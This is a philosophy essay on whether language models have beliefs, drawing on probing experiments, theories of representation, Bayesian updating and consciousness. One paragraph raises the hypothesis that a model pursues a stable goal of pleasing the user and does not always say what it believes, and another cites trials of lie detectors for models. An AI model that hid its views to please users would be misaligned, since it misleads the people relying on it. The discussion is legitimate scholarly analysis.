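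Language models probably have both kinds of state. Millière and Buckner describe tests of whether a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Models usually get such sentences right, and do worse when researchers erase information about grammatical number from their activations. That information has a narrow use, like a speaker's stored grammar. A model can also explain the rule because it has learned from grammar books, and it may use quite different weights to do so. What a model has learned about kangaroos is a better candidate for a belief, since it can help with questions about pouches, zoo permits or crossword clues.

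A state needn't be used in every relevant case to count as a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words only imperfectly meet standards such as inferential integration. A model could therefore fail to use a stored fact in some relevant cases, and that fact could still be as well integrated as many human beliefs.

### What the state is about

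In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against several theories of what makes an inner state represent something. They look for representations in a model's activations, so their results bear on standing beliefs indirectly, through the weights' lasting tendency to produce those activations.

Informational theories require that a state carry information about what it represents. Fred Dretske's strict version says that a state *r* carries the information that *p* only if *r* makes *p* certain, given suitable background conditions. Looser versions require only that *r* make *p* more likely:

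$$P(p \mid r) = 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(p \mid r) > P(p).$$

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not describe the rules or the board. Probes could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

The oak's rings meet the looser version too, so carrying information can't be enough. Causal theories add that the state must affect what the system does. This matters for Othello-GPT because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, even if the model never did. So the researchers altered the activations as if a square had changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

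According to structural theories, relations among the inner states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In one experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with some examples of how to describe the 1's position. After examples that covered only north and east, the model could also describe positions to the south and west. It could still do the task when they rotated the grids. But structure alone can't determine what a state is about, since a map of one town would fit any other town with the same layout.

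Teleosemantic theories explain what a state means by its purpose. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept it because it helped toads catch flies. Appealing to purpose lets these theories explain error, as any theory of belief must. If a state meant whatever caused it, a state usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees would mean "fly or bee" and would never be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein think training can play the same role as evolution, since it keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not.

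Millière and Buckner are more cautious. Learning to predict the next token gives a model's states the function of tracking plurals, but plurals are part of language, and it is less clear that it gives any state the function of tracking animals. They discuss a proposal by Mollo and Millière that later training can give states this kind of function. Human raters prefer factually accurate answers, so this training selects states that help the model get the facts right. If the proposal is correct, a model's state could be about kangaroos partly because raters marked down mistakes about animals.

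Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in cases like this, the model may still have representations, but ones that are very complex and sensitive to context.

### Whether text can connect a model with the world

Critics object that no arrangement of states inside a model can be about kangaroos if the model has only processed text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who send messages through it. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what a catapult is, because it has never seen anything on the islands.

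Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a chain of causes does connect models with animals. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model. They also point out that representation doesn't always need direct contact. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

The woman who learned about kangaroos at school may never have encountered one either. A critic can answer that she had seen other animals, which helped her understand the teacher's words. This is a fair objection for a model trained only on text, but many models now also process images.

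Experiments offer a better reply. In one study, transformers learned to predict sequences produced by a hidden process. Though trained only on its outputs, they developed activations that matched what an ideal observer would believe about the process's hidden state. The processes studied were much simpler than an island with people on it, but the result shows that a system can learn about what produces its data without observing it directly.

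Connecting a model's words with the world still wouldn't show that it has a mind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats whether a speaker's words are meaningful and whether the speaker has a mind as separate questions, since a person with many beliefs could recite French sentences phonetically without knowing any French. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words have meaning because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. It objects that the model might use such a mapping without doing so intentionally, so the argument gives no reason to attribute mental properties to the model.

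### Whether predicting text rewards tracking the truth

A well-known argument that language models lack beliefs starts from their training. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how they tend to combine. Shanahan wrote of the bare model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If training rewards only good predictions, it favors a false continuation that people often write over a true one that they don't. Nothing in such training seems to require the model to distinguish truth from falsehood.

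Levinstein and Herrmann reply that denying that a language model has beliefs because it aims only to predict text confuses a goal with the means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to decide what to buy. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict what people will write.

Arithmetic shows how this could work. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, too many for a model to rely on having seen each sum often. Most people who write out a sum get it right, so a model that can work out that 347 + 586 = 933 will predict their text better than one that can't. Something similar happened when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock times. At first it memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general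 method, did well on new examples too, and dropped what it had memorised.

The training data in that experiment contained no mistakes, so predicting the data and getting the sums right were the same task. Ordinary text contains mistakes. Someone who writes "We use only ten percent of our" will probably continue with "brain", although the claim is false. To predict this, a model has to represent what such a writer would say. Truth is often useful for prediction because many writers arrive at it independently, while their errors vary. But when a myth is widespread, a model predicts better if it tracks common opinion.

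The reply therefore shows only that prediction could produce beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this. They cite models from biology and philosophy in which a creature gains nothing from accurate beliefs, or from having beliefs at all, and conclude that the question is largely empirical. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) adopts this view and adds that states with the role of beliefs would help AI systems solve many kinds of problem.

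### Holding something true

A state can represent that kangaroos are marsupials without being a belief that they are. A person can suppose it for the sake of argument, or think about the fact that her sister believes it. The content is the same in each case, but its role differs. A belief is available as a premise wherever it is relevant, while a supposition is normally used only within the argument or story it was made for.

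Models separate some of these roles. Probes have shown that they can represent a character's false belief and the true situation at the same time. A follow-up study, described in a survey by van Duijn and colleagues, found evidence that these representations are better and more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. If a model goes back to treating kangaroos as marsupials when a story ends, without a reminder, that default is a good candidate for what it holds true.

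A sceptic can say that the default is just another role. Developers train models to write as a knowledgeable assistant, and such an assistant would accept what reference books contain. The model might then represent the assistant's opinion about kangaroos just as it represents a detective's opinion about car keys. This is hard to rule out, because any opinions of the model's own would match the assistant's on most subjects. But if the assistant's opinion guided everything the system did outside stories, and nothing it did revealed a different one, that opinion would have most of the features we expect of a belief.

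Current tests can't settle whether a model believes a particular statement. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) concludes from trials of four lie detectors that the detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Believers also hold things true with different degrees of confidence. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that no current method measures a model's confidence reliably. If researchers ask the model, the random choice of tokens affects its answer. If they count how often it repeats an answer, the result depends on settings the user controls. They can also read off a token's probability, but that isn't the probability of a claim. Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly answer the worry about asking the model. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the model's other responses combined.

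### Revising a belief and reasoning with it

Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to revise it given strong evidence against it, and that the owner ought to revise it only if they can. A state that its owner couldn't revise would therefore not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this rules out beliefs in language models, whose weights stay fixed in use. They reply that models can still learn from their context, for example by responding to corrections.

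That reply is a better defense of passing thoughts than of lasting beliefs. If biologists reclassified kangaroos tomorrow and a user showed a model the announcement, the model might stop calling them marsupials for the rest of that conversation, but it would call them marsupials again in the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, on Helton's view, a model might have occurrent beliefs while its weights contain only unchanging representations that are not beliefs.

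But a person could be in the same position. A woman with a brain injury that stops her forming new long-term memories might read the announcement, accept it, forget it overnight and call kangaroos marsupials at breakfast. We would hardly conclude that she had never believed kangaroos were marsupials. She can respond to the evidence whenever it is in front of her, but she can't retain the result. If Helton's condition allows for her, it should also allow for a model that responds properly to evidence within a conversation.

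The ideal Bayesian reasoner that served as a standard for model editing can serve here too. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence in a hypothesis *h* after some evidence *e* is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

If Henry thinks his car keys are equally likely to be in the drawer or the refrigerator, and a housemate who is right 80% of the time says they are in the drawer, he should become 80% confident that they are.

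Atkinson (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models, tested before any assistant training, updated more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models interpreting a series of experiments. When they answered without reasoning first, they ended up giving the right hypothesis, on average, over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian would. The stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent within one conversation but often conflicted between conversations, and consistency between conversations matters more for a lasting belief.

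*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared what models wrote during games with beliefs read from their activations. Early in a game, the internal readings followed Bayes' theorem more closely than the written answers did. But in the more complex games this advantage didn't last, and the internal readings' agreement with the theorem had fallen by more than half by the third turn. These results show that models find it easier to respond to the first piece of evidence than to keep track of a long series. People often update badly too, so the results don't show that models have no beliefs.

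Besides changing in response to evidence, a belief should combine with other beliefs. Researchers who traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts, which is roughly what Stich's second mark of belief requires. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a failure called the reversal curse, in which a model gets "A is B" right but not "B is A".

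Whether such steps count as reasoning depends on the standard. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take her premises to justify her conclusion. Many philosophers find this too demanding because it would rule out unconscious reasoning and reasoning by most animals. Nicholas Shea instead distinguishes a step that depends on particular contents, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from a procedure that works the same way for any subject.

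Millière and Buckner describe transformers that learned a procedure of the second kind for tracking the values of variables in simple programs. They also cite evidence that language models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, and that a model's knowledge of the world can override it. People similarly accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable.

### Acting on it

Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to believe *p* is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. A system without desires would therefore have no beliefs, however much information it stored.

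A person who spent her life sending messages could have beliefs and desires, so the fact that a chatbot only produces text doesn't show that it can't act. Some models also control robots, and many now work as coding agents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such agents breaking a task into steps, editing several files, running tests and changing the plan when it fails. It is natural to say that an agent opened a file because it believed the error was there and wanted to fix it.

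They see three complications, however. An agent's goals come from its user, it starts each session without memory of earlier ones, and its training and instructions may give it competing tendencies rather than a unified set of goals. The lack of memory is the least serious, because some agents now keep notes and the weights last from one session to the next. An employee can also take her goals from somebody else and still have beliefs, but she usually has her own reasons for doing the job, and an agent may not.

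A model's answers can vary between conversations, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. That would explain the differences, but most of these beliefs would last only as long as the conversation. The second is that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. But almost any answer might please somebody, so this reply needs evidence of the goal besides the answers it is meant to explain.

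The instability seems to lessen in larger models, whose answers passed Ren and colleagues' checks for consistent beliefs more often. There is also disagreement about how much of a desire a believer needs. Millière and Buckner explain that Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn which outputs help it achieve a goal. He reserves "desire" for systems that also reason about their goals and develop a coherent set of them through learning. Arguably, many agents built on language models pass the first test and few pass the second, so it matters whether a belief has to work with desires or only with goals.

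### Consciousness

By "access" to a belief, Stich means both that people can report the belief and that they have a characteristic experience when they call it to mind. In adults, the two normally go together. A language model can report that kangaroos are marsupials, but it may have no experience when it does.

Some philosophers think conscious experience is essential to belief. Pitt denies that a sleeping person literally believes anything, and Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes tendencies to have conscious experiences. The later *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* also explains belief through such tendencies. One reason for this view is that we hold people to rational standards for their beliefs but not for their subdoxastic states. We might criticise someone for believing a silly rumour, but not for how her visual system compares two images. If consciousness explains that difference,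 a state that could never become conscious would be more like the comparison of images than like a belief.

People who don't think belief requires consciousness usually point to what beliefs explain. The woman's belief about kangaroos shapes what she infers and does, even when she isn't conscious of it. A functionalist would count any state with the same role as the same belief. Researchers who work on AI often avoid the issue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, attributes beliefs to AI systems while declining to attribute minds or consciousness to them. This is a choice about how to use the word "belief", so a philosopher who thinks belief requires consciousness wouldn't accept it as an argument.

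Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some researchers think consciousness depends on the physiology of living things. Others accept that a machine could be conscious but think transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops. So anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness has good reason to deny that today's models believe anything, however well they represent and reason about kangaroos.

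### The argument for attributing beliefs

The argument that some language models have beliefs has the following steps. The label after each premise shows whether experiments could test it or whether it depends on a theory of belief or of belief content.

1. A system believes that *p* if it has an enduring partial state that represents *p*, and if it treats *p* as true, can reason with it and revise it, and acts on it in pursuing its goals. (Theory)
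2. The weights of some language models are in enduring partial states that are specific to particular facts. (Empirical)
3. Because of these states, the models produce activations that carry information about those facts and affect what they write, and training selected the states for this. (Empirical)
4. A state with these features represents the fact in question. (Theory)
5. The models rely on these facts by default, and treat fictions, suppositions and other people's opinions differently. (Empirical)
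6. They use the facts in many kinds of inference, and set them aside when the context contains good evidence against them. (Empirical)
7. Being able to revise a belief within a conversation is enough, even if the change doesn't last. (Theory)
8. When the models work as agents, these facts help to determine what they do in pursuit of a goal. (Empirical)
9. A goal that comes from a user or developer is enough for belief. (Theory)
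10. Therefore, some language models believe some propositions.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will reject the first premise, while an interpretivist could reach the conclusion without the premises about inner representation. The premises that activations carry information and affect answers have better empirical support than the premise that models treat their default view as true. The argument also requires a single state to meet every condition, but most of the experiments tested one or two, often in different models and on different facts. A model might therefore believe that Paris is in France but have no belief about a question it answers less consistently.

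### Why belief would not settle moral status

Even if a model believed that kangaroos are marsupials, it wouldn't follow that anyone could harm it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention one important view of harm, on which a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants. On this view, a system that had many beliefs but wanted nothing could not be made better or worse off. Deleting its belief about kangaroos would only make it less accurate.

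If Stalnaker is right that belief and desire come as a pair, a believer would also have desires, and those desires, rather than its beliefs, would be the reason to consider its interests. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that moral status may require full consciousness as well as desires.

A being can matter morally without having beliefs. A newborn baby may have no beliefs about the world, but it can be in pain, and most people think this is reason enough to care how we treat it.
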